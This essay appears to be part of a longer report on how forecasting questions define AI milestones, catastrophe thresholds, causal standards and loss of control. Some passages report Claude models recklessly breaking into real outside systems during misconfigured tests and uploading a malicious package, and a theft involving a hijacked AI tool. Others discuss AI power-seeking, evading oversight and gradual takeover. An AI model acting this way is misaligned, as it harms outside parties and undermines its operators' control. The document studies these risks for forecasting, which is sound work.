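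Adamczewski treats the definitions as two phrasings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. The argument for pooling is that readers will remember only one number anyway, and they now mostly get the earlier one. Of seven articles that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the date for full automation. Pooling makes sense if respondents understood both wordings the same way, but if half of them were forecasting adoption, 2073 is an average of dates for two different events.

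These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years later. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but on 31 October 2025 Grace (2025) still described the results as "coming soon" in an *FAQ* on the survey's methods. As of May 2026, the AI Impacts blog had no post reporting them.

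The label HLMI has also had other meanings. Müller and Bostrom's survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) used it for machines that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports a median of 2030 from its forecasters. Because this definition leaves out all physical work, a reader could easily mistake the whole gap between "HLMI by 2030" and "HLMI by 2047" for a disagreement about progress, though part of it may be.

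### Possible, existing, demonstrated or in use

"Machines can do this job" could mean at least four things, and a question has to choose one.

| What the question asks | What the resolver has to establish |
|---|---|
| Could somebody build it? | How an experiment would go that nobody has run |
| Does it exist? | What companies have on their own servers |
| Has anybody demonstrated it? | Whether there is a credible public result |
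| Is it in use? | How many firms or workers rely on it |

The AI Impacts surveys ask whether somebody could build the AI. They count an individual task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not the lab would want to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three later stages: the first system has the capability, probably inside the company that developed it; the capability is deployed; and it has measurable effects on society.

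The dates for these can be far apart. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, according to studies that Sarma and colleagues cite. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would presumably agree, since he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

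A common example in AI forecasting shows what happens when a question is about the wrong one of the four. Suppose someone forecasts in 2000 that by 2020 a program will be able to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level, having learned only by playing against itself. By 2020 the forecast looks right, because AlphaZero had learned chess and Go this way and its design would very plausibly work for Othello. But suppose nobody has built the Othello program. If the question is whether such a program exists, the answer is no, and a forecaster who said 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81 instead of the 0.01 they would have got if the answer were yes.

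A forecaster who anticipates this will stop thinking about the technology. If the program has a 95% chance of being feasible by 2020, and a 30% chance of being built if it is feasible, the best forecast is about 29%. Nearly all the uncertainty is then about whether any programmer will build it as a hobby. The Dota 2 question and the Montezuma's Revenge item had the same weakness.

The alternative is a counterfactual criterion, which is met if a system could have been built or could have passed, even if nobody built or tested one. For Othello, the criterion could be more than 95% confidence that someone who ran the experiment with 2020 technology and a stated budget would succeed. Forecasters can then think about AI instead of whether anyone will run the experiment. The drawback is that no published result settles the question, so an expert has to judge the likely outcome of an experiment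 that was never run. The question also needs to specify how much money and time are allowed, since "could build it" means little without those limits.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had to make this kind of judgement when scoring predictions in August 2026. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), had given an 80% chance that AI would be able to organize a birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, including the invitations, the food and the cake. Every component seemed to be in place, but Cotra could find no documented case. Two AI models helped with the scoring. According to Anthropic's Fable, it had probably happened without anyone publishing it, but according to OpenAI's Sol, it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but marked the prediction as unclear, partly because setting up the agents might take more effort and money than anyone wants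 to spend on a child's party.

Cotra found planning a wedding with 100 guests much easier to score. Plenty of people would pay for an AI that could do it from start to finish, and Cotra would have heard about the first one, so the lack of news was evidence that no AI could. It seems sound for resolvers to treat a missing demonstration as strong evidence against a capability when somebody had a good reason to attempt one, and as very weak evidence otherwise.

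### "Every", "99%" and "most"

The next choice is how much of the work AI has to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of them. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. On these answers, raising a question's threshold from 90% to 99% adds 25 years to the forecast.

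OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", but Sarma and colleagues note that this doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. It could mean more than half of all tasks, working hours or wages, and a system could meet one of these thresholds without meeting the others.

Whether a percentage applies to the whole economy or to each occupation can also affect whether a milestone is met. If an economy has ten occupations of equal size, and AI can do 97% of the tasks in nine of them and 40% in the tenth, then it can do 91.3% of all tasks. That meets "most" and "90% of tasks", but not "99% of tasks" or "90% of the tasks in every occupation". With "every", the forecast depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate, just as a forecast about a list of tests depends on the hardest test.

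The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, combines several of these choices in one milestone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercially available system meeting two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
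- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is more precise than HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do better than "human workers" without saying which ones, while the institute names a percentile and a year. Fixing the year keeps the bar from rising as AI helps people get better at their jobs. The institute also leaves out physical work, so a shortage of good robots can't delay the milestone, and it allows a machine to cost more than a person. But the system has to be on sale, so a model that a company kept for its own use would not count.

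The median expert put the milestone in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) in 2047. Both dates assume that the milestone is reached before 2100, to which each group gave a median probability of 80%, and news reports could easily misquote them by leaving that condition out. For the experts, the overall chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional date of about 2057. Group medians don't combine exactly this way, but the correction is clearly several years.

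Strictly, the forecasters were predicting when more than half of the institute's panel would agree that such a system exists, so they also had to allow for the panel's caution. A footnote in the institute's summary also makes the threshold less clear by describing the milestone as beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations.

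### Counting the hours saved

A definition can also avoid a threshold altogether and measure how much labour AI has replaced. A list of questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned in 2023 takes all the hours people worked in that year and what they were meant to produce. It then asks how many fewer human hours the same output, or a close substitute, would need in a later year:

share automated = 1 − (hours needed later ÷ hours needed in 2023)

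If some piece of work took 1,000 hours in 2023 and takes 400 in 2035, the share of labour automated is 60%. Machines don't have to do any task alone, so the measure counts the time saved when an accountant works twice as fast with an AI assistant, which neither of the AI Impacts definitions would count. The base year is essential because more than 99% of labour is already automated relative to the time when most people farmed.

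The list's own example shows that it is hard to measure how much work has been automated. It includes an estimate that 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated, because people now write their own emails instead of dictating letters. But the time they spend writing emails is human labour too. If a batch of letters took a secretary an hour, and the manager now spends 20 minutes typing the emails, the saving is two-thirds (or somewhat more, counting the time once spent dictating). A resolver who looked only at the number of secretaries would miss the manager's 20 minutes.

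The percentage also depends on which substitutes somebody decides are close enough to count as automation. The list counts a restaurant's ordering screens as automation of waiters' work, even though a waiter may be more attentive. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that a restaurant can also redesign its menu and service around what machines do well, and that portable music players gave people a different experience from a concert hall without automating it.

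The word "need" also leaves open whether the hours are those that employers could save or those they have saved. The list includes questions of both kinds. One is how long it will take to go from 15% of labour automated to 60%, and another is how long it will take to go from the point where automating 10% is *possible* to the point where automating 60% is. The list describes the second as harder to resolve, and it is, because payrolls and surveys of working time record what firms do, not what they could have done.

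### Taking the humans away

Cotra's definitions also start from productivity, but they ask what would happen if one side stopped working. In another post, Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three milestones for any sector of the economy:

- *Adequacy*: without any humans, the machines would still make some progress, however slow.
- *Parity*: losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing all the humans.
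- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the humans left. Chess is already there, because a human partner only gets in a computer's way.

Cotra applies them first to AI research. An AI company reaches parity when it would do better to fire all its human technical staff than to give up its AI agents. Earlier in 2026, Cotra used a different threshold, which is met when firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. Cotra expects both thresholds to be met at about the same time, although the second is somewhat more demanding.

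The two thresholds could differ by more than that. Suppose the company's present rate of progress is 100, its staff alone would manage 10 because everything they do now relies on AI, and the agents alone would manage 15. The company has reached parity, but firing the staff would cut its progress by 85%. Under the older threshold, the agents alone would have to manage more than 75. Parity therefore depends as much on the staff's reliance on AI as on what the agents can do alone, and a company could move towards it simply by letting its staff forget how to work without the agents.

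These choices matter more when the milestone is close. Cotra estimates that if a forecaster expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecaster's median time to it. Cotra guesses that AI will reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity another couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that. All three are counterfactual criteria, and nobody may notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company will hand its research to agents that can barely do it.

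### Two definitions applied to Claude Fable

A judge could apply the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone to Claude Fable, the Anthropic model that helped Cotra with the scoring. The model is commercially available, as the milestone requires. In June 2026 it finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra thinks is close to a typical ten-year-old's time. But in August Cotra concluded that AI agents were far from being able to plan an ordinary wedding. If event planning counts as a primarily non-physical occupation, that conclusion is nearly enough for a no, because the milestone covers "every" such occupation and the judge needs only one in which the system clearly falls short.

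Justifying a yes would take far more work. The judge would need a list of occupations and their tasks, a measure of how well the 90th-percentile professional did each task in 2025, a fair comparison with the model, and the cost of both. The closest study is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They had experienced workers evaluate AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

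That is evidence about work, and a resolver could use it for a question with a lower bar. But the projection is for "minimally sufficient quality", and a model could reach that on every task without beating the best tenth of professionals at any of them. The tasks are also limited to those a language model can attempt in text, which leaves out much of what makes office jobs hard, such as keeping a project going for weeks. Cotra notes a similar bias in the predictions about parties and games, where tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. The most urgent gap is the 2025 baseline, because nobody seems to be recording how well 90th-percentile professionals performed across all these occupations, and by 2040 it will be too late to measure.

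To assess parity, the judge needs to know how fast Anthropic's research would go without its AI agents and how fast it would go without its technical staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the first. In its survey, 59% of Anthropic staff said that tasks AI is well suited for take a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of other Americans who use AI at work. By that 59%'s estimates, such tasks would take at least four times as long without the agents.

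The survey doesn't measure what the agents would achieve alone. More than half of the staff, compared with 5% of US workers, think that by 2030 AI will be capable of at least 80% of the work they do now. But that is a forecast, and the remaining 20% might be the part that keeps the rest on course. In a post on the three milestones, Cotra guesses that a company run by agents alone would grind to a halt within weeks. If that is true of Fable, the answer on parity is no, but it is one forecaster's judgement about AI agents in general. Observing the staff during an outage of the agents, and the agents during a long staff holiday, would test both sides of the comparison, although a few days of either would mostly show how well people had prepared.

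## Defining an AI catastrophe: thresholds and causes

A question about an AI catastrophe has to specify how much harm counts and what would make AI the cause. Resolvers can usually look up a figure for the harm. The cause is harder to determine, because resolvers can agree on every fact about a disaster and still disagree about whether AI caused it.

### How much harm

The Forecasting Research Institute set two thresholds for AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, gives them as follows:

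- *Catastrophe*: more than 10% of humans die within five years.
- *Extinction*: the human population falls below 5,000.

A group of 5,000 might well die out later. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post that compares forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, cites a median estimate of 4,169 for the smallest population at which a species can survive in the wild. But such a low threshold makes the forecast depend on whether people in remote places survive. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that millions of people live very remotely, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. One team put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand. If an AI killed everyone except them, the extinction question would resolve no.

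Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) measures falls in population instead of deaths. It defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in any period of five years or less, and near extinction as a fall of at least 95% within 25 years. The catastrophe threshold agrees with the tournament's for a sudden disaster, but in a slower one births can offset deaths. The world's population now grows by roughly 70 million a year, or 350 million in five years. If a disaster killed 900 million people evenly over five years while births and other deaths continued as usual, about 11% of humanity would have died, which is a catastrophe in the tournament. But the population would have fallen by only 550 million, or less than 7%, so it would not count as one on Metaculus.

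Legislators have set much lower thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the harm must come from a single incident involving one of several listed model behaviors. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes these as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous crime, and loss of control.

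New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article, so a question that cites the act should specify the version.

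A question writer can borrow these numbers but not the whole definition, because the two laws define a risk that companies must assess in advance. A resolver has to judge whether an event has already happened.

| Threshold | People harmed, at a population of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 51 dead or seriously injured (or over $1 billion in damage) |
| Tournament catastrophe | About 830 million dead |
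| Metaculus near extinction | About 7.9 billion fewer people |
| Tournament extinction | Everyone except 4,999 |

"AI catastrophe" can therefore mean an event with 51 victims or one with roughly 800 million. Even the two strictest thresholds are far apart, since 415 million people could survive what Metaculus defines as a near extinction.

Forecasts vary with the threshold, but by less than the death tolls that define the thresholds. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Metaculus users gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe would become a near extinction, with forecasts spread from 13% to 86%.

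When a threshold is set in dollars, it can be unclear what counts as damage. A reader of *Probability of AI caused disaster* pointed out that technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion when the Chinese model DeepSeek became famous, and asked whether that would count. The author thought question writers meant more direct damage, but two of the questions in the post didn't exclude falls in share prices.

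Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* does exclude most of them. It also combines deaths and money by counting each death as $10 million. If an AI-piloted aircraft crashed, killing 40 people and doing $700 million of damage, the total would be $1.1 billion and the crash would qualify. The same crash would meet neither of the thresholds in SB 53 unless enough other people were seriously injured.

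### Four ways to be the cause

Question writers have used at least four standards for deciding whether AI caused the harm.

- *Necessary cause*: the harm would not have happened without AI. In the tournament, AI had to be the direct or proximate cause of extinction. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain that this covers events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" AI's substantial involvement in the year before.
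- *Main cause*: AI mattered more than anything else. The Metaculus series requires a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, suggests thinking about who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that no human reviews, its collapse counts.
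- *Contributing cause*: AI made a real difference, possibly along with many other things. This is the standard in SB 53.
- *Named cause*: somebody the question trusts says that AI did it. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* relies on an official report or an article from a major news organization. A panel of experts could also vote.

The "but for" test is the most precise of the four, but it can exclude clear cases. Bavli (2018), in *Counterfactual Causation*, describes the common view that the test fails when each of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose an AI agent and a human gang attack the same power grid at the same time, and either attack would have caused the blackout. The blackout would have happened without the AI, so the test doesn't count the AI as a cause, although it plainly contributed.

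The test can also include too much. A war between two countries over chip factories might not have happened without AI, even if no AI system fired a shot. The tournament's requirement of "substantial involvement" within a year helps exclude such cases. But the time limit would also exclude an attack in which a terrorist group stored an AI-designed virus for 14 months before releasing it, because the AI's part would have ended too early.

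Lawyers haven't found a formula that avoids these problems. Justice Kafker called causation a "continually contested concept" in the law of negligence in *Doull v. Foster*, where Massachusetts' highest court had to choose between the "but for" test and one based on substantial contribution. A court can at least hear witnesses, while most resolvers have only news reports and the wording of the question.

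Forecasters seem to respond to how a question words AI's causal role. *Probability of AI caused disaster* compares two Manifold questions with deadlines a year apart. One required an AI to kill 100,000 people through malice, recklessness or poor judgement. The other required a million deaths or $100 billion in damage "directly attributable to AI", and human misuse of AI could qualify. The second had the higher probability, 32%, despite its higher death threshold. The damage clause probably explains some of the difference, and few people had traded on the first question, so the comparison is only weak evidence about causal wording.

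### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A November report in Futurism on Binance's investigation said the hackers prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

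The loss is more than six times a threshold of $1 billion. Binance would have to recover about 84% of the money to bring the loss down to that threshold. Whether the event counts as an "AI incident" therefore depends on the causal standard.

| Standard | Did AI cause the theft? |
|---|---|
| Necessary cause | Unclear: the hackers may have had another way in |
| Main cause | No: the hackers planned and carried it out |
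| Contributing cause | Yes, if the hijacked tool gave real help |
| Named cause | No if the FBI decides, possibly yes if a news report is enough |

The first verdict is unclear partly because "without the AI" has two reasonable meanings. If it means that Binance never had the tool, the hackers would have lacked that route and might have failed. If it means that Binance gave ordinary software the same access, the hackers might have hijacked that software instead. Segal's argument doesn't settle the matter, because a plan made up mostly of ordinary steps can still fail if one other step is removed.

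The Manifold question on a $1 billion incident has more detailed rules. The incident must be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and must not have been possible without the AI. It counts if people start something that an AI then largely leads, but not if they use the AI as a tool. The creator will resolve cases in between as N/A, which cancels the bets.

When a trader asked about people who instruct an AI to cause a disaster, the creator replied that it depends on who does the planning. The Binance hackers had been planning for months, so the theft probably wouldn't resolve the question as yes. No seems most likely, though N/A is possible if it turns out that the tool found its own way to the money after the hackers took it over. Another of the creator's comments supports yes, because it counts "unintended actions" by a sufficiently general AI, and Binance didn't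 intend the theft. However, the creator didn't specify in that comment whose intentions matter.

Hijacked tools are hard to classify under other wordings too. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* excludes an AI that correctly follows the orders of an authorized human. That exclusion wouldn't cover a similar hijacking that killed people, because thieves are not authorized. Metaculus forecasters give an 80% chance that an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" will cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. According to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, the Metaculus question excludes disasters that a human orders and those due to human negligence. The Binance theft would probably be excluded because humans ordered it, and perhaps also for negligence if the exchange had left its tool badly protected.

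SB 53 requires the model to do one of the listed things, so a contribution alone isn't enough. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists autonomous cyberattack among those things. A tool that obeyed the hackers at each step wouldn't qualify, and the law may not cover the model it ran on. Stolen cryptocurrency should still count as harm, because the final definition covers "loss of" property as well as damage to it. An earlier draft, in another California Assembly analysis, referred to "rights in money or property".

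### Clear agency and little harm

Several incidents from the summer of 2026 have nearly the opposite features. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

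The AI's role is much clearer here than at Binance because no human attacker chose these targets. But nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, so every question with that threshold would resolve no.

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* sets a damage threshold of $100 million for 2026. It counts an AI that "operates in ways not intended by its developers", evades oversight, or behaves autonomously in harmful ways. The break-ins easily meet the first condition, as would many ordinary software faults, so forecasters are mostly estimating whether damage will reach $100 million.

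If one of the break-ins had cost $2 billion, people would have argued about the cause. A resolver could have called it negligence, because the models could not have reached a real system without a human's misconfiguration. The testers had also ordered the attacks, although not on those targets. A question writer interested in how often AI systems act against their operators' intentions would do better to ask for a count of documented cases, with no minimum damage, and to ask about cost separately.

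### Questions nobody would survive to score

However a question is worded, a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction can't collect a payout. A catastrophe well short of extinction could also prevent payouts by shutting down the platform. A commenter on a Manifold question about a billion deaths doubted that many people expected the site to exist afterwards, and proposed asking about a dramatic disaster with at least 100 deaths instead.

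Some question writers have tried to keep the original subject by changing when the question resolves or how forecasts are scored. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky created a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 that resolves N/A in 2027. Traders can profit before then by selling if the price rises, but they are then forecasting the price, which depends on what other traders think. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found this market at 13% and a similar one without the early closing at 5%. The post suggests that traders in the second market had more reason to bet on no, or that Yudkowsky's question attracted people who share his worries. The tournament has the same weakness because it scored its long-range questions partly by how well people predicted each other's forecasts.

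More precise definitions don't help resolve a question if nobody can wait for the answer. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Jhrosenberg explains in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that collapse meant a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years without a break. A clairvoyant could easily apply this definition, but no resolver ever will. It may still help ensure that two people in an argument mean the same thing.

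Question writers therefore ask about smaller or earlier events instead. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, thinks extinction markets trade more like opinion polls, and built a series of Manifold questions on AI disasters of increasing size. The reasoning is that plagues, wars and financial crashes roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by about the same factor. If AI disasters do too, the frequency of small ones is some evidence of how likely large ones are.

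The difficulty is that the top of the ladder is a long way up. One listing gave a 78% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 100 people before 2040. From 100 deaths to everybody is about eight tenfold steps. If each step halves the probability, the chance of extinction is

0.78 × 0.5⁸ = 0.3%

If each step keeps 80% of the probability, the chance is 13%. Those two numbers cover most of the disagreement between sceptical superforecasters and worried traders, so the lower thresholds can't settle it unless enough disasters happen to measure the share kept at each step. An AI that waited until it could kill everyone would also cause no smaller disasters first.

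### How the Conditional Trees study chose its indicators

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock complained of "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Conditional Trees was a systematic attempt to find such proxies. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, using the tournament's definition of extinction. They then named earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this probability a lot.

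The interviewers and several colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions, and each interviewer had the final say on questions drawn from their own interviews. They drafted several versions of each question and looked for hypothetical cases in which it would wrongly resolve yes or no. They also moved thresholds that would have made the answer nearly certain in advance, since nobody learns much from a question like that.

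The study measured this as *value of information*, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief about extinction. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, and an indicator event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise that to 5%. By consistency, if it doesn't happen the risk falls to

(0.01 − 0.10 × 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 0.56%

Learning the answer reduces the forecaster's uncertainty, on the standard entropy measure, by about 9% on average. If the event has only a 0.1% chance, the average reduction is below 0.1%, even though the event would be just as alarming.

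Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. The team used those answers, together with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose a shorter list of questions. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of these, and 11 experts answered a few each. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

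The most informative question was about an AI disaster with many deaths and an ineffectual response, and it reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by 6.3% on average. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI's "superalignment" project would succeed, reduced it by 0.28%. Nine of the study's 13 questions were more informative than all ten from the platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the study's were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

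The comparison was easy to win because the platform questions had become popular for other reasons. With eight raters, one strong opinion can also raise a question's average a great deal, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that this happened with several of the top questions. The scores measure how far forecasters expect to change their minds, and the first real test comes when questions resolve in 2030. Still, choosing a substitute because it is informative seems much better than choosing it because it is easy to resolve, though even the best substitute left about 94% of the uncertainty in place.

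### Gradual loss of control

Most of these definitions assume that a catastrophe is a distinct event. But people could also hand over decisions to AI systems a little at a time, with good reasons at each step, until they could no longer take those decisions back. This may be the outcome many researchers fear most, and almost none of the wordings described so far would cover it.

SB 53 and the $1 billion Manifold question require a single incident. The tournament requires mass deaths and AI involvement in the year before them, although the decisive step might have been 20 years earlier. An exclusion for AI that follows authorized orders would rule out the whole process if people had authorized all of it. Population thresholds don't help either, because if everybody stopped having children, the population would fall by only about 4% in the first five years.

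Forecasters run into this problem even with ordinary categories. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, a forecaster who estimated the chance of a major war added that a takeover by misaligned AI might be hard to classify. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, gave AI its own category in a set of forecasts on such precursors, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 40%. Some of that spread may come from different ideas of what belongs in the category.

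A question writer can widen the definition of harm. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics about a broader set of outcomes, including major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. This broader set covers a miserable future in which few people die, but not a comfortable one in which people report being happy and have no say over anything. Reported well-being is also a poor resolution source if AI systems run the survey or influence what people report.

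The other approach is to look for signs of lost control that somebody could document at the time. Two of the Conditional Trees indicators do this:

- *Administrative disempowerment*, by 2030: AI systems in some country do at least one of several listed things, such as preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.
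- *Power-seeking*, by 2050: developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has done something like acquire significant resources or manipulate people.

The administrative disempowerment question was the most informative of the 2030 questions for both groups. A yes would raise the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk about 13-fold from 0.25%, and the experts' about twofold from 16.8%. But a government that deliberately used AI to keep its opponents from voting might also meet the criteria, even though people would still be in control. The power-seeking question could resolve no even if an AI did seek power, because it requires developers to notice the problem and try to stop it. They might notice nothing, or depend on the system too much to switch it off.

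A question could instead ask about failed attempts to take control back. For example, it could ask, "Before 2035, will a national government announce that it is withdrawing an AI system from a public service, and then reverse the decision within a year because the service can't run without it?" A resolver could check this from public records, and the question doesn't require deaths or proof of what the AI intended. It would still count some harmless cases, such as a tax office that brought its AI system back because it had let its old software lapse. It also depends on governments trying to withdraw AI systems, which they may be least likely to do where they rely on AI most.

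## The letter and the spirit of a question

Suppose somebody had asked the question about withdrawn AI systems, and the only case before the deadline was the tax office that let its old software lapse. The literal answer would be yes, but the question's writer wanted to know whether people were losing control of AI, and would think the answer should be no. Some question writers plan for such cases with a *spirit clause*, a sentence on how the resolver should treat the question's intent.

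### Three kinds of spirit clause

- A *tie-breaking clause* brings in the intent only where the wording is doubtful. Manifold's *AI for AI 2* (2024) is about an AI that can work as a senior machine-learning engineer. Its creator warns that it will resolve "somewhat subjectively" and gives the "overall idea", which is a model that can do the technical part of the job as it was in 2024. Example tasks follow, and anyone unsure whether some other task counts can go back to the idea.
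- An *overriding clause* puts the intent above the text even where the text is clear. In an online discussion of badly written markets, one forecaster proposed a note that calls the resolution method a guideline and adds that "ultimately the intent of the question, as interpreted by the question author, overrides".
- An *amending clause* lets the author rewrite the criteria later. Manifold's *AGI When?* has draft criteria that "may be updated to better match the spirit of the question".

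With an overriding clause, forecasters may not learn how the resolver understands the intent until the verdict. An amendment gives them new text to read before the verdict, but it can come long after they have bet. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), about an AI that can do an intern's work, addresses this by giving its creator one month, until 20 July 2024, to modify the criteria in response to feedback. The description also has an entry from February 2025, after that deadline, labelled as an AI summary, so the line between amending a question and explaining it isn't sharp.

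*AGI When?* sets no such limit, and even a small clarification can matter a lot to someone who has already bet. The last year offered was 2049. One trader, who had bet everything on "after 2025", worried about losing it all if AGI arrived in 2051. Other traders replied that the 2049 option also covered later years.

Under Metaculus' *Question Writing* guidelines, a question should not give its author the authority to resolve it. Authors can still state their intent, but someone else will interpret it.

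### Rules and principles

David Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* compares writing forecasting questions to accounting. American accounting relies mainly on detailed rules, while international accounting relies more on general principles. People who write rules try to cover every case in advance, while those who write principles set out perhaps a dozen aims, such as consistency and full disclosure, and work out the details when a case comes up.

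A company might end its financial year on 18 December to keep a big loss on 23 December out of its accounts. This is plainly cheating under a system of principles, but under a system of rules it is cheating only because a rule fixes the year-end date. Every new law or financial product can open another gap in the rules, and clever accountants will use it until somebody writes a new rule to close it.

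One of the two premises of Manheim's argument concerns trust. Rules are useful when nobody trusts the people who will make the decisions, and companies do put pressure on their accountants. But rules still require trust in the people who write them, and the accountants who draft standards have conflicts of interest too.

The other premise is that rules make outcomes easier to predict and to automate. A speed camera, for example, can measure speed but can't judge whether somebody is driving unsafely. However, detailed rules need frequent updates if they are supposed to match an intent, and people then have to predict the updates as well. Manheim warns that rules can give a false sense of predictability.

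Forecasters want clear rules, while the people who read or pay for the forecasts want an answer to what they meant to ask. A question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could turn into a forecast of how fast countries rolled out tests, which would be acceptable to a forecaster but not to a health official.

Manheim proposes keeping the rules and stating the principles that guide people in writing and interpreting them, rather than going back to principles alone. A pundit who predicts "increased Chinese aggression" can claim success whatever happens, whereas a question about a death in a confrontation in the South China Sea has a definite answer. Sometimes the author can make the criteria themselves looser. A question about whether Democrats will pass the gun bill H.R. 2280 with 51 votes in the Senate is precise, but it could resolve no if Congress put the same provisions into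 another bill. Manheim prefers to ask about "a bill such as H.R. 2280", but admits that this is harder to resolve.

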